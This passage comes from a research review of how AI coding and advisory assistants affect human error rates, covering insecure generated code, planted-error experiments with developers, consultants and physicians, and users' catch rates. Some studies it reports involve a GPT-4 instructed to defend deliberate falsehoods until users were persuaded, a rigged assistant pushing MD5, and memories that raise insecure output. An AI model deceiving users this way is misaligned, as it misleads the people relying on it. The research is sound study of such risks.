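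## Tasks the assistant does well and tasks it does badly

The share of wrong suggestions, a in the formula, is the easiest of the four quantities to measure because it requires no participants. Researchers give a model programming tasks and check the code it writes. The share of insecure programs ranges from about one in eight to about three in four. The tests differ in their tasks, models and checking methods, and each of these can change the rate a lot.

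### Tests of the model alone

In 2021, Hammond Pearce and several colleagues gave GitHub Copilot 89 programming scenarios, each built around a well-known type of security weakness. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable. Papers still cite this figure, although GitHub replaced the model they tested long ago.

*Security of LLM-generated Code* (May 2026) reports a much higher figure. Seven assistants, including GPT-4o and Claude 3, each answered the same 81 requests for Python code, and at least 73% of each assistant's programs had one or more weaknesses. This does not mean that assistants got worse after 2021, because the requests came from a collection built to test security, and the judges were CodeQL and GPT-4o, which can both be wrong. The choice of judge alone can change a rate fourfold. In an older test of Copilot, CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of the programs,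 while people who read the same programs found it in 74%.

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, avoided this problem by attacking the code. They tested 32 models from seven companies on 119 short tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. The model received the start of a file, with the function's name, a comment on what it should do and the libraries it could use, and had to write the rest. The requests did not mention security. The researchers put 100 answers per model and task, 380,800 in all, through ordinary tests and an attack, each aimed at one particular weakness. An answer that survives the attack may still have other flaws, so the measured rates of flawed code are minimums.

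Among OpenAI's main models, the share of all answers that worked but were insecure fell from 30% for GPT-4o (2024) to 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026). For Google's models, that share barely changed, from about 31% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the share of answers that worked rose from 69% to 94%. Among only the answers that worked, the insecure share therefore fell from about 45% to 30%. This last comparison is the relevant one for someone who keeps only code that passes its tests.

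A newer or cheaper model can be less secure than another model from the same company. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model from 2026, was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 types of weakness that the researchers examined most closely. Nine of their 22 comparisons between a company's main model and its smaller one showed a statistically significant difference, and the smaller model did worse in eight of those nine.

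Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, concluded that the risk depends on the task and hardly at all on the model. They asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini for the same three office scripts, which collected product prices from a website, sent emails and sorted files. Then they had Claude Code, a coding agent, list up to five vulnerabilities in each script. All nine scripts reached that limit, so the counts couldn't show whether one model's code had more vulnerabilities than another's. A larger test by Santos de Moura and colleagues did find differences between models. When a task made cross-site scripting a likely flaw, for example, OpenAI's newest main model never included it in working code, while the two newest Qwen models, from Alibaba, almost always did.

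### Flaws that models share and flaws that depend on the language

Nearly all the models failed to prevent two types of security flaw. One is log injection, in which a program copies outside text into its log without removing line breaks, so an attacker can add false entries. The other is the same omission in HTTP headers, the lines of instructions that a web server sends along with a page. Removing the line breaks is a single step in both cases, and GPT-5 did it in more than half of its working answers on headers, so current models can do it. They seem to leave it out because the request doesn't require it.

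Other flaws depended on the programming language. In one group of tasks, which involved checking the signature on a login token, 73% of the working answers in Go and 71% of those in C were insecure because they accepted a signature made with any of several algorithms. In Python the figure was 4%. The usual Python library requires the programmer to name the algorithm to read a token, so almost every answer named one.

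On tasks that involved reading a file in YAML, a data format, 80% of the working Python answers were insecure, compared with none of the JavaScript ones. The JavaScript library is safe by default. The Python tasks imported an unsafe loader at the top of the file, and most answers used it. About one in five called the safe loader instead, and all of those were secure. Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that models use the easiest option that the language or the request offers, whether or not it is safe.

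Greater ability sometimes led to new flaws. For tasks that involved searching text, earlier models used a plain search, while the newest main models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the search term as a regular expression, which describes a pattern to match. This makes the search more flexible, but someone who controls both the pattern and the text can make it run for an extremely long time.

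C had the highest rate of insecure answers for 27 of the 32 models, mostly because C programmers have to write protective functions that other languages supply. Yet a separate group of C tasks, on memory safety, had the lowest rate for every model. Knowing that an experiment uses C is therefore not enough to predict its result.

### How the request changes the rate

If models take the shortest path, asking for a specific safer one should help. The largest test of this on complete applications is *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, in which Andročec had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex build 100 web applications with and without a paragraph of security requirements, such as hashing passwords, protecting against cross-site request forgery and setting secure cookies. With the paragraph, scanners reported an average of between 13 and 14 problems per application instead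 of about 20, a 35% reduction after adjusting for the type of application. Serious problems in the code that the agents wrote themselves fell from 103 to 54.

Most of the improvement was in settings that scanners detect easily, such as missing security headers. These take about the same effort to fix in a small application as in a large one, which may explain why the reduction in reported problems was around 40% for simpler applications and 26% to 30% for more complex ones. Andročec did not confirm that anyone could exploit these problems.

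The paragraph also had a drawback, because the agents treated it partly as a list of features to build. Among Node.js applications whose specifications had no users or accounts, 95% included a login or session package when the request contained the paragraph, compared with 45% when it did not. All the serious advisories that came only from newly added packages traced back to three packages, one each for storing sessions, hashing passwords and connecting to a database. Other packages do the same jobs without the vulnerable components. The 12 applications that used only these alternatives had no serious advisories, while the 67 that used at least one of the three had an average of 5.1. Much of the risk depends on which package the model picks. The agents chose the packages themselves, so the comparison between these two groups is weaker than the main one, but it matches the finding on YAML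 loaders.

Other tests of security instructions have had mixed results. *SecureForge* (2026) reports that more than 13% of code from leading models remained vulnerable even when the request asked for secure code and included the checking tool's rules. Automatically searching for better instructions cut the rate by up to 48%. In SusVibes, a set of 186 requests for new features in existing projects, hints about the vulnerability did not help, and only 11.8% of the strongest agent's solutions were secure. Andročec's explanation is that an instruction helps when the agent is choosing defaults for a new application, but can change less when those choices have already been made.

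Context can also raise the rate of vulnerabilities in an assistant's code. Some assistants remember a user's preferences between sessions. In *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026), memories of insecure habits raised the average vulnerability rate by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points.

### Why the model's rate does not predict the user's

A test of the model alone does not measure people's baseline error rate, so it cannot show whether the assistant would make a particular person's work better or worse. Asare and colleagues tried to compare Copilot with people on cases from the history of C and C++ projects in which a programmer had introduced a vulnerability that someone later fixed. According to the summary in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), Copilot reproduced the flaw more often than the fix, but less consistently than a human would. However, the researchers had chosen the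 cases because a human got them wrong, so the human error rate was 100% by design and Copilot could only match it or do better.

Test designers also pick tasks that contain traps. This is sensible for comparing models, but the rate they measure then applies to tasks with traps. Ordinary work contains fewer traps, though nobody knows how many fewer.

Users ask again, combine answers and edit them rather than simply accepting a random answer. Santos de Moura and colleagues calculated how often a model produces at least one secure, working answer in 50 tries, and every company's newest main model did better on this measure than with one try. The extra answers would help a user who can tell which of the 50 is secure, but would be of little use to someone who can only see that the code runs.

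When users edit an assistant's output, they can add flaws as well as remove them. In the linked-list experiment, out-of-bounds writes in one function were more common in the assisted students' code than in code that the same model wrote alone. Testing the model alone on the same task would therefore have underestimated how common that flaw was in the students' code.

### Consultants within and beyond the model's reach

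Experiments outside programming have varied the task more deliberately. In 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues studied 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group for *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The frontier in the title is the uneven boundary of what a model can do. A model can do one task well and fail at another that seems equally difficult to a person.

The researchers first measured each consultant's skill with a task done without AI. They then randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training on how to write prompts. About half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks that GPT-4 could do well. They had to invent a new shoe for a neglected group of customers and plan its launch, including dividing the market into customer groups and writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked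 25.1% faster, and graders rated their work more than 40% higher in quality. Consultants who had scored in the lower half on the first task improved by 43%, and those in the upper half by 17%.

The other consultants worked on one business case, which the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. They had to decide which of a clothing company's brands the chief executive should invest in, using interview notes and a spreadsheet of sales figures. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed what the figures meant. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants found the right answer, compared with 70% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had both GPT-4 and the training. Graders still rated the AI users' written recommendations more highly, including those that argued for the wrong brand.

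The accounting from the first section fits this result. Suppose that GPT-4 always named the wrong brand and that everyone consulted it. The consultants then caught 70% of its errors without the training and 60% with it. Because the baseline error rate was only 15.5%, they would have had to catch 84.5% to break even. A group can therefore end up worse off even when most of its members notice that the assistant is wrong.

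The experiment shows that an assistant can make skilled people do worse at their own work, but not how often this happens, because the researchers deliberately chose a task on which the model failed. When the paper was formally published in March 2026, Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute (2026) stressed how closely the tasks resembled real consulting. This realism supports the general lesson more than the particular numbers, because the experiment used GPT-4, a model from 2023, and current models are far stronger.

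### The better of person and machine

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest review of such experiments, is often cited as evidence that people and AI do badly together. It covers 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The 370 results used different scales, so the researchers converted each to Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

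The person and the AI together did slightly worse than whichever of them did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07), but much better than the person alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). The second comparison corresponds to the net effect, which the programming experiments were trying to measure. A manager can use the first to decide whether to keep the person involved.

In one experiment in the review, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people with the AI's advice with 69%. People with advice were therefore 14 points more accurate than people alone but four points less accurate than the AI alone. When the same researchers used photographs of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%, which was nine points above people alone, the better of the two.

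This pattern held across the review. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgment. This is the link between c and b described in the first section.

People working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone when they had to choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), but better when they had to create something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain on creative tasks was not statistically significant, because only 34 of the 370 results came from such tasks, but the difference between the two kinds of task was (p = 0.006). The researchers' explanation is that creative work includes routine parts that an AI can fill in, whereas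 in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI both made the whole decision, so one of the two answers was redundant.

Programming is mostly creation, so one might expect gains, but it also involves many decisions about whether to accept a suggestion. The review also covers mainly older AI systems. Almost all of the variation in its results (an estimated 98% for the comparison with the better of the two) reflects differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular one. Explanations and confidence scores, which designers often add to help people judge an AI's advice, made no significant difference.

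### Hard for people and hard for the model

Asare and colleagues saw a possible benefit from Copilot on the harder of their two problems, and some later papers took this to mean that assistants help most with hard tasks. Readers often take the consultant experiment to show that assistants do harm on hard tasks. The two claims use "hard" in different senses. The business case in the consultant experiment was hard for GPT-4 but easy for consultants, more than four in five of whom solved it unaided.

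In the formula, b is high when a task is hard for the person, and a is high when it is hard for the model. The assistant's effect depends on both.

| | The model usually gets it right | The model usually gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People usually get it right** | Little to gain or lose | Harm, unless people catch most errors (the business case) |
| **People usually get it wrong** | Large gain (working Google logins with Copilot) | Errors with or without help (the missing server name check in Java) |

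Xu and colleagues, who showed people a model's two most likely answers, also measured how well people and GPT-5-mini each did alone on several kinds of question. The people were paid online participants, and the scores in the table are for the majority answer of up to three of them.

| Questions | People | GPT-5-mini | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench (varied reasoning tasks) | 29.7% | 61.6% | 31.9 points |
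| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 44.3% | 68.2% | 23.9 points |
| FACTS Search (looking up facts) | 69.4% | 86.7% | 17.3 points |
| SHADE-Arena (detecting deception by an AI) | 42.2% | 57.8% | 15.6 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 12.5% | 19.3% | 6.8 points |
| Hidden Agenda (detecting deception) | 83.3% | 81.7% | −1.6 points |

We can't tell where the model could help just from how difficult a question is for people. People found Humanity's Last Exam hardest, but the model could give them little help there. It could help most on BIG-Bench, the second hardest for people. People did worse on BIG-Bench than on SHADE-Arena, while the model did better on BIG-Bench.

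Excluding one set of questions that was too easy for the model, the model was right on 68.9% of questions and people on 49.9%. People were right and the model was wrong on 8.9%. If these figures describe the same questions, the model was right and people were wrong on about 28%, so the assistant had about three times as many chances to help as to harm. Stronger models should have fewer chances to harm, provided people's own ability stays the same.

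Experiments in medicine and law have found gains or no difference more often than the business case would suggest. In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues had 50 doctors diagnose written cases using their usual reference works, and gave a random half of them GPT-4 as well. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which is not a clear difference. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors probably lost more by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice. In the formula, u was low, which keeps any effect small.

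The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Diagnoses pooled from doctors and AI models were more accurate than those of either group alone, because the two groups made different errors. But the doctors gave their diagnoses without seeing the AI's answers, so they could not over-rely on them.

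In 2025, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues gave students legal assignments to complete with OpenAI's o1-preview, with the legal research assistant Vincent AI, or without AI. Both tools raised the average quality of the work. The students using o1-preview handed in some invented material. Those using Vincent AI, which bases its answers on legal sources it retrieves, handed in about as much invented material as the students without AI.

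### The same mechanism in the programming experiments

The programming experiments involved different flaws, and a and b vary by flaw. In the Stanford experiment, the Python tasks on encryption and signing required people to choose a library and a method. Many choices work but few are secure, and ordinary tests don't show which are. The assistant picked poor ones, such as the trivial cipher and the `ecdsa` library. Unassisted participants looked in the documentation, which contains the warnings. So a was high, b was lower than it might have been, and c was low because nothing visibly went wrong.

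The results on YAML loaders may also explain why the participants who pasted the assistant's earlier answers into new requests kept getting the same library. An import at the top of a file strongly influences what a model writes below it, so including a weak library in the request made another insecure answer more likely.

In the linked-list experiment, participants had no library to choose. The flaws came from handling memory addresses, which students and the model did about equally badly, so the assistant could make little difference. Both experiments used models of the same family in the same year, so model strength cannot easily explain why only one found harm. The difference in tasks is a better explanation, although the results could also differ by chance.

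The result for password storage was the opposite of the result for encryption. Developers with Gemini got password storage wrong about half as often as those without AI, probably because a safe method takes only a few lines of code once someone knows it exists. Developers and Gemini both usually left out a defence against cross-site request forgery, and having the assistant made no difference.

Two of the experiments tested for SQL injection with models from different generations, which gives a rough way to separate the effect of the model from that of the task. The flaw was more common among assisted participants than unassisted ones in the Stanford experiment, but less common with either version of Gemini than without AI in the Gemini experiment. We would expect this reversal if newer models more often write prepared statements by default. However, the differences are small enough that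 chance could account for either one, and the participants in the Gemini experiment were more experienced and wrote in Python instead of JavaScript. Running the Stanford database task again with a current model and a new unassisted group would separate these explanations.

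## Experiments that plant errors in the suggestions

To measure how often people notice wrong suggestions, some researchers plant errors at known points in the assistant's advice, let people work with it, and count how many errors remain in the finished work. Tests of the model alone and two-group experiments don't measure this.

This design measures the catch rate directly, but the researchers choose a, the share of suggestions that are wrong. Suppose people make a certain error 20% of the time when they work alone, and catch 30% of wrong suggestions. If the assistant suggests the error every time, 70% of the finished work contains it, which is 50 points worse than working alone. If the assistant suggests it 10% of the time, only 7% of the finished work contains it, which is 13 points better, even though the people and their catch rate are the same. When a is high, an experiment will therefore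 nearly always show harm, whatever the assistant's effect in ordinary use.

If the experiment also has an unaided group, it can give a threshold. Setting the two error rates equal, a·(1−c) = b, gives

a = b / (1−c)

In the example, this is 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29%. An assistant with a lower error rate helps on balance, even though its users miss most of its errors.

### Developers who were offered insecure code

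Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, gave three Python tasks to 30 professional developers from three companies. The developers had ten years of programming experience on average. Ten used a chat assistant that turned a request in English into a block of code, ten got inline completions, and ten had no assistant. The researchers did not tell the developers that both assistants would suggest insecure code on exactly these tasks.

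The first task was to encrypt social security numbers. The assistant suggested a weak mode of encryption, which turns identical blocks of text into identical blocks of output, and a key written into the code, where anyone who can read the program can find it. The second task was to fetch student records from a database, and the assistant suggested a command open to SQL injection. The third was to look up a website's internet address by running a system command. The assistant switched on an option that lets an attacker add their own commands, a flaw called command injection.

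The table shows how many developers handed in work with each flaw and, in brackets, in how many of those cases the flaw came from the planted suggestion.

| Flaw | No assistant | Inline completions | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key written into the code | 4 of 9 | 8 of 10 (4) | 10 of 10 (9) |
| Weak encryption mode | 1 of 9 | 3 of 10 (3) | 8 of 10 (8) |
| SQL injection | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 (9) |
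| Command injection | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 (3) | 7 of 10 (7) |

With the chat assistant, the planted code ended up in 33 of the 40 places where it could have appeared. An average catch rate of 18% would be misleading, because three developers made all seven refusals and the other seven developers accepted everything.

On SQL injection, a floor effect hid any harm from the planted error. Nine of the ten developers with the chat assistant accepted the flawed command, and nine of the ten without any assistant wrote a flawed one.

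The chat assistant would have to suggest a fixed key in about 49% of cases before it did more harm than good, the command option in about 29%, and the weak mode in only 14%. These thresholds assume that people who get a good suggestion keep it. They also rest on very small groups, and the 14% depends on one unaided developer who chose the weak mode. Still, they help us judge an ordinary assistant, unlike the headline figure of 70% to 100% vulnerable code.

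Oh and colleagues report that the three groups differed significantly over all tasks, but their test treats several results from one developer as if they came from different people. Fisher's exact tests comparing the chat group with the unaided group on each flaw give p-values of about 0.01 for the fixed key, 0.006 for the weak mode and 0.07 for command injection.

Most people in the chat group sent a short request such as "Generate AES encryption", skimmed the answer, checked that it ran and handed it in. Four said they were not confident they understood the code. The unaided developers did not check for security much more carefully. Four of them happened to find the same web page, whose example used a random key and a secure mode. Eight avoided command injection without ever considering it, because the dangerous option is off by default. The assistant mostly replaced a safe example or a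 safe default, and only rarely the developer's own knowledge.

The three developers who refused some of the suggestions had different reasons. One did not open the assistant for the last task because she had noticed on an earlier task that its answer stopped her from thinking of others. Another doubted that the tool worked at all and was worried about function, not security. The third recognized the flaws. He used a prepared statement for the database and tried to generate a random key, but ran short of time and used the fixed one. For the system command, he kept the dangerous option and wrote a filter that rejects two special characters. Oh and colleagues count this as secure, but the filter lets a semicolon through, which is enough to start a second command on many systems. The chat group may therefore have caught six planted flaws, not seven.

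The inline group accepted the planted code in 13 of 40 places, but they did not necessarily catch the error in the other 27. Several developers pasted code from the web, and the assistant made no suggestion when someone pasted a complete piece of code, so they never saw the planted code where this happened.

In a separate survey, Oh and colleagues asked 238 people, 214 of them students, how much they trusted such tools. About half said they often or always trusted inline completions, but only 12% said so of tools that write code on request. In the lab, developers accepted far more bad code from the tools that write on request. The survey participants were also asked to identify the vulnerable lines in two pieces of code. 41% found the flaw in handling a key, 19% found the flaw in encryption, and only 8% found both. They knew that something was wrong and where to look, so inattention can't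 fully explain the low catch rates on this kind of flaw.

### Passwords, with and without a rigged assistant

Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, tested whether security prompts, warnings about insecure suggestions, and official guidelines on password storage would help 76 freelance developers catch bad advice while writing code to store passwords. In three of the four conditions, a manipulated assistant resembling ChatGPT suggested MD5, an old method of scrambling passwords that is so fast to compute that a thief can test enormous numbers of guesses.

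All of these made developers more aware of security, but 32% of those the researchers notified about the insecure recommendation still accepted a weak solution. They mistook it for a secure one and were often confident about it. The catch rate after a notice was therefore at most 68%, much higher than the chat group's 18% in the other experiment, though the two rates may not be comparable because the flaws and the developers differed.

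Some of the same researchers then studied the same kind of task with ordinary assistants. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) let 80 freelancers use whichever assistant they liked and varied only the instructions. Developers told both to use AI and to store the passwords securely scored higher on security than developers who did not use AI. Going without AI was partly the developers' own choice, so the comparison is not clean. But the result is in the same direction as that of the experiment with unaltered Gemini, in which the assistant roughly halved the rate of insecure password storage.

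The two password studies don't contradict each other, because one always had the assistant give a bad answer and the other used whatever answers current models produce.

Even the harm from suggesting MD5 depends on what users would have done without the suggestion. In a study of this task from before AI assistants, every student who wasn't told to store passwords securely stored them as plain text. MD5 is a bad answer, but it would have been an improvement for those students.

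### Wrong answers outside programming

Liu and colleagues planted errors in conversations with GPT-4. Participants ranked 15 items by how useful they would be for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarized a 700-word science article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers prepared a wrong ranking for the survival task, 11 false statements for the summary and 20 for the trip, and instructed the model to defend its errors if anyone questioned them.

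The scores from this study do not show what share of the planted errors people caught. For the summary and the trip, Liu and colleagues divided the number of false statements in the final answer by the number they had planted. Someone who never asked about a museum could not repeat its false ticket price, so a low score may only mean a short itinerary. For the ranking, they compared each person's results with and without the assistant, then rescaled the differences so that the person whose results dropped least scored 0 and the person whose results dropped most scored 1. Someone who scored 0.5 could therefore have done better with the assistant than alone.

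The study recorded how people let errors through. On the trip task, participants who adopted the most false statements copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and edited little. Those who adopted fewer false statements pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the text afterwards. On the article task, some participants with low scores spent the first seconds only reading the task page, which nobody in the high-scoring clusters did.

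One group of nine participants did become suspicious, paused over the ranking, and typed a question to the assistant. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" The model had instructions to give a plausible reason, and these participants usually accepted it. One who argued with GPT reported that "it convinced me". People who notice an odd answer can therefore still miss the error if they check only with the assistant that made it. These patterns are correlations, however, and Liu and colleagues note that haste or low motivation could produce the same behaviour.

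Physicians also miss planted errors, even after training in how to use AI. In a randomized trial published in *NEJM AI* (2026), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 physicians who had taken a course on using AI. Half received correct advice from ChatGPT on every case, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the wrong advice lowered scores on those cases by about 23 points.

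This trial compared an assistant that is wrong half the time with one that is never wrong. It had no unaided group, so we can't tell whether either group did worse than it would have done alone. A trial by Jabbour and colleagues comes closer to answering that. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), they found that systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and that adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

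Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) included an unaided group, which the ChatGPT trial lacked. In three experiments, they gave 1,372 people short reasoning puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Participants outside the unaided group could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to get some puzzles right and others wrong. When people consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about four times in five, a catch rate of roughly 20%.

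In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 points where it was right and lowered it by about 15 points where it was wrong, compared with people who had no chatbot. If a share a of its answers is wrong, the net gain in points is

25·(1−a) − 15·a = 25 − 40a

The average gain in accuracy from using the chatbot falls to zero when 62.5% of its answers are wrong. A chatbot that was wrong half the time would still have raised average accuracy by 5 points, because people working alone often got these hard puzzles wrong.

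### Errors that the model made by itself

Researchers can check the results of planted-error experiments against errors that a model makes naturally. They let the model answer questions without interference and sort the results afterwards by whether it was right, so nobody chooses the errors or how often they occur.

Xu and colleagues did this with 122 of the low-confidence questions on which people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers. The model was wrong on 76 of them, so the error rate a was 62%, higher than in several experiments with planted errors.

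| GPT-5-mini's main answer | Correct without help | Correct with its two answers | Took over a suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 77% |
| Wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 61% |

People adopted a suggestion in 61% of cases where the model was wrong, but did no worse than people working alone. The model's errors fell on questions that four out of five unaided people also got wrong (second column), so there were few correct answers for a wrong suggestion to replace. Rejecting the suggestions didn't help much either, since people who did so found the right answer only 29% of the time, compared with 22% for those who adopted one. (Adopters were sometimes right because the second suggestion could be correct when the first was not.) On hard questions, people can reject an error without being able to correct it, and the catch rate in the formula counts only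 cases where they do both.

Experimenters usually plant errors in tasks that people can do unaided, because otherwise they could not measure the harm. In the consultant experiment, for example, most people solved the business case without GPT-4. Natural errors also occur in such tasks, but less consistently, so experiments with planted errors probably overstate the harm done by each error that users accept.

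The harm can also occur without planted errors, as in Shi and colleagues' study of AI safety judgments, where the model's natural errors lowered people's accuracy. On the items the model got wrong, unaided people answered correctly almost twice as often as in Xu and colleagues' study, so their accuracy had further to fall.

The share of suggestions that people accept is consequently a poor guide to the damage.

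| Experiment | Wrong suggestions that people took over | Correct work on those items, compared with no assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues, chat assistant | 83% | 43 points lower |
| Oh and colleagues, inline completions | 33% | 18 points lower |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | about 80% when consulted | 15 points lower |
| Xu and colleagues | 61% | 5 points higher (not significant) |

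*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the assistant was rarely wrong, unlike assistants with planted errors. Pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with the model's help, and its prediction was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%). Compared with their unassisted readings, 477 diagnoses changed from wrong to right. Even if every wrong prediction had turned a correct diagnosis into an incorrect one, there would have been 120 new errors, about a quarter of the number corrected. When so few predictions are wrong, the share of them that users catch hardly affects whether the assistant helps or harms overall.

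It may still matter for the individual patient. If people check less when errors are rare, experiments with frequent planted errors overestimate the catch rate in everyday use, and the thresholds calculated above would be too favorable to the assistant.

### How far planted errors resemble real ones

Researchers try to plant plausible errors, which may be harder to notice than many real ones. Liu and colleagues chose false statements for the article that a reader could detect only by reasoning about the context, and confirmed in pilot tests that the errors seemed natural. They acknowledge that this does not reproduce the randomness of real hallucinations. Their model also never corrected an error when a user objected, whereas a real one sometimes does. Both choices probably lower the share of errors that users catch.

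In the code experiment by Oh and colleagues, however, a developer who knew the planted flaws had a fair chance of spotting them. The weak encryption mode appears by name in the suggested line, and the SQL injection is a textbook example. Real assistants also produce these flaws, as the one in the Stanford experiment did with SQL injection.

Some of the natural errors in Xu and colleagues' study were much easier to notice than others. On 18 questions, both of the model's suggestions were wrong but most people still answered correctly, often because one suggestion was nearly right and easy to fix. On 15 others, most unaided people were right, but most people who saw two wrong suggestions were not. Some of these questions were matters of taste or humour, and others were tedious logic problems that people could avoid working through by taking a suggestion. Whether people notice an error seems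 to depend less on who made it than on whether checking it takes more effort than they are willing to spend.

Participants may also assume that a tool supplied by researchers works. One developer first picked a secure encryption mode, but accepted the assistant's weak one while fixing an unrelated error message, and then accepted its fixed key as well. He said he "really believed" the assistant would give him a key of the right length. But the developer who refused three of the four planted flaws did so because he did not know whether the tool was reliable, and he said he would have used its code if he had known it was. Most people who use an assistant every day have seen it work many times, so they could well trust it more than participants do in the lab. In that case, the experiments would understate how often users accept errors.

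The low stakes are a more serious objection. Oh and colleagues paid their developers $12 and concede that people may care less about security in code that has nothing to do with their jobs. Time was also short, and one security specialist said he was too rushed to make his code secure. Liu and colleagues set time limits so that people would need the assistant to finish, and told them to use it, which raises u and leaves little time for checking.

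Evidence is mixed on whether higher stakes would make users accept fewer errors. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for each correct answer and told them whether they had been right. Overall performance changed, but wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered accuracy. However, a few cents per puzzle is a much lower stake than a person's career, and Liu and colleagues suggest that high stakes might even increase reliance, because people who follow the assistant can blame it for mistakes.

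After a developer writes code, software companies also have coworkers review it, automatic tools scan it and testers attack it before it goes into use. Oh and colleagues deliberately studied the developer as the last line of defence, so their figures describe the code a developer hands over. An organization that reviews code well would ship fewer of these flaws, whether a person or an assistant introduced them.

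## What participants know and what they are told to look for

Three developers in the experiment by Oh and colleagues refused some of the planted code, but only one of them recognized the flaws. Unless they are lucky, people catch a flaw only if they know about that kind of flaw and are looking for it at the time. Their knowledge depends on whom the researchers recruit, and one sentence in the instructions can direct their attention. The programming experiments differ in both participants' knowledge and instructions, so either could help explain why the results disagree.

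### Security training and copied code

Perry and colleagues counted how often participants copied the assistant's output directly, and compared people with and without security experience. They also pooled assisted and unassisted participants to estimate how much a security class changed the odds of a secure answer. In the last column, a number below 1 means people without the class did worse.

| Task | Outputs copied, no security experience | Outputs copied, security experience | Odds ratio for a secure answer without a security class |
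|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 22.4% | 9.2% | 0.24 |
| Signing | 15.0% | 16.7% | 0.75 |
| Sandboxed directory | 5.0% | 4.7% | 0.14 |
| Database | 25.3% | 6.7% | 0.96 |
| C strings | 0% | 0% | 3.9 |

On the database task, people without security experience copied one output in four, and people with it copied one in 15. SQL injection is a standard example in security courses, so trained participants probably recognized the risk of joining user input into a command. On the signing task, the two groups copied about equally often. The flaw there was in how a library generated its random numbers, and someone who did not know the library could not have seen it in the copied lines.

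Copying less did not reliably lead to more secure answers. The gap in copying between participants with and without a security class was largest on the database task, yet having taken a class made almost no difference to the security of their answers there (p = 0.955). On the sandboxed directory task, both groups copied at the same low rate, but participants without a class had much lower odds of a secure answer (p = 0.028). These estimates are very rough, and none passes the correction for multiple tests. The copying rates are also an imperfect measure of accepted errors, because they include copies of good outputs and give more weight to participants who sent many requests.

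Over all five tasks, the odds ratio for a secure answer was 0.52 (p = 0.049) for not having taken a security class and 0.53 for having the assistant. By this estimate, someone with a class and an assistant had about the same odds of a secure answer as someone with neither. The model applies the same odds ratio for the assistant to everyone, so it cannot show whether the assistant harmed untrained people more. With only 14 unassisted participants, the study was too small to test this.

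### How skill can turn help into harm

Whether an AI assistant increases or reduces errors can depend on the user's skill. In the Gemini experiment, about 40% of freelance developers without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 19% of those with Gemini. A hypothetical team of specialists might make this mistake only 5% of the time without AI. If they took all their password code from Gemini and checked it no better than the freelancers did, their error rate would rise to 19%.

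Specialists would presumably check better, but to do no worse with the assistant than without it, they would have to reject about three-quarters of the insecure code that the freelancers accepted. They might manage that if they read every suggestion closely, but perhaps not if they were in a hurry. Expertise therefore makes harm possible, because the assistant can replace more good work, but it also helps people avoid that harm.

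The experiments do not fit a simple version of this explanation, in which assistants help weak programmers and harm strong ones. The clearest signs of harm come from the Stanford experiment, where 62% of participants had programmed for five years or less. The professionals and freelancers in the two 2026 experiments were more experienced and did no worse with an assistant. But general experience is a poor guide to the baseline error rate for a particular flaw. For example, every professional in the Java experiment left out the check of the server's name.

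### Experience in the Gemini experiment

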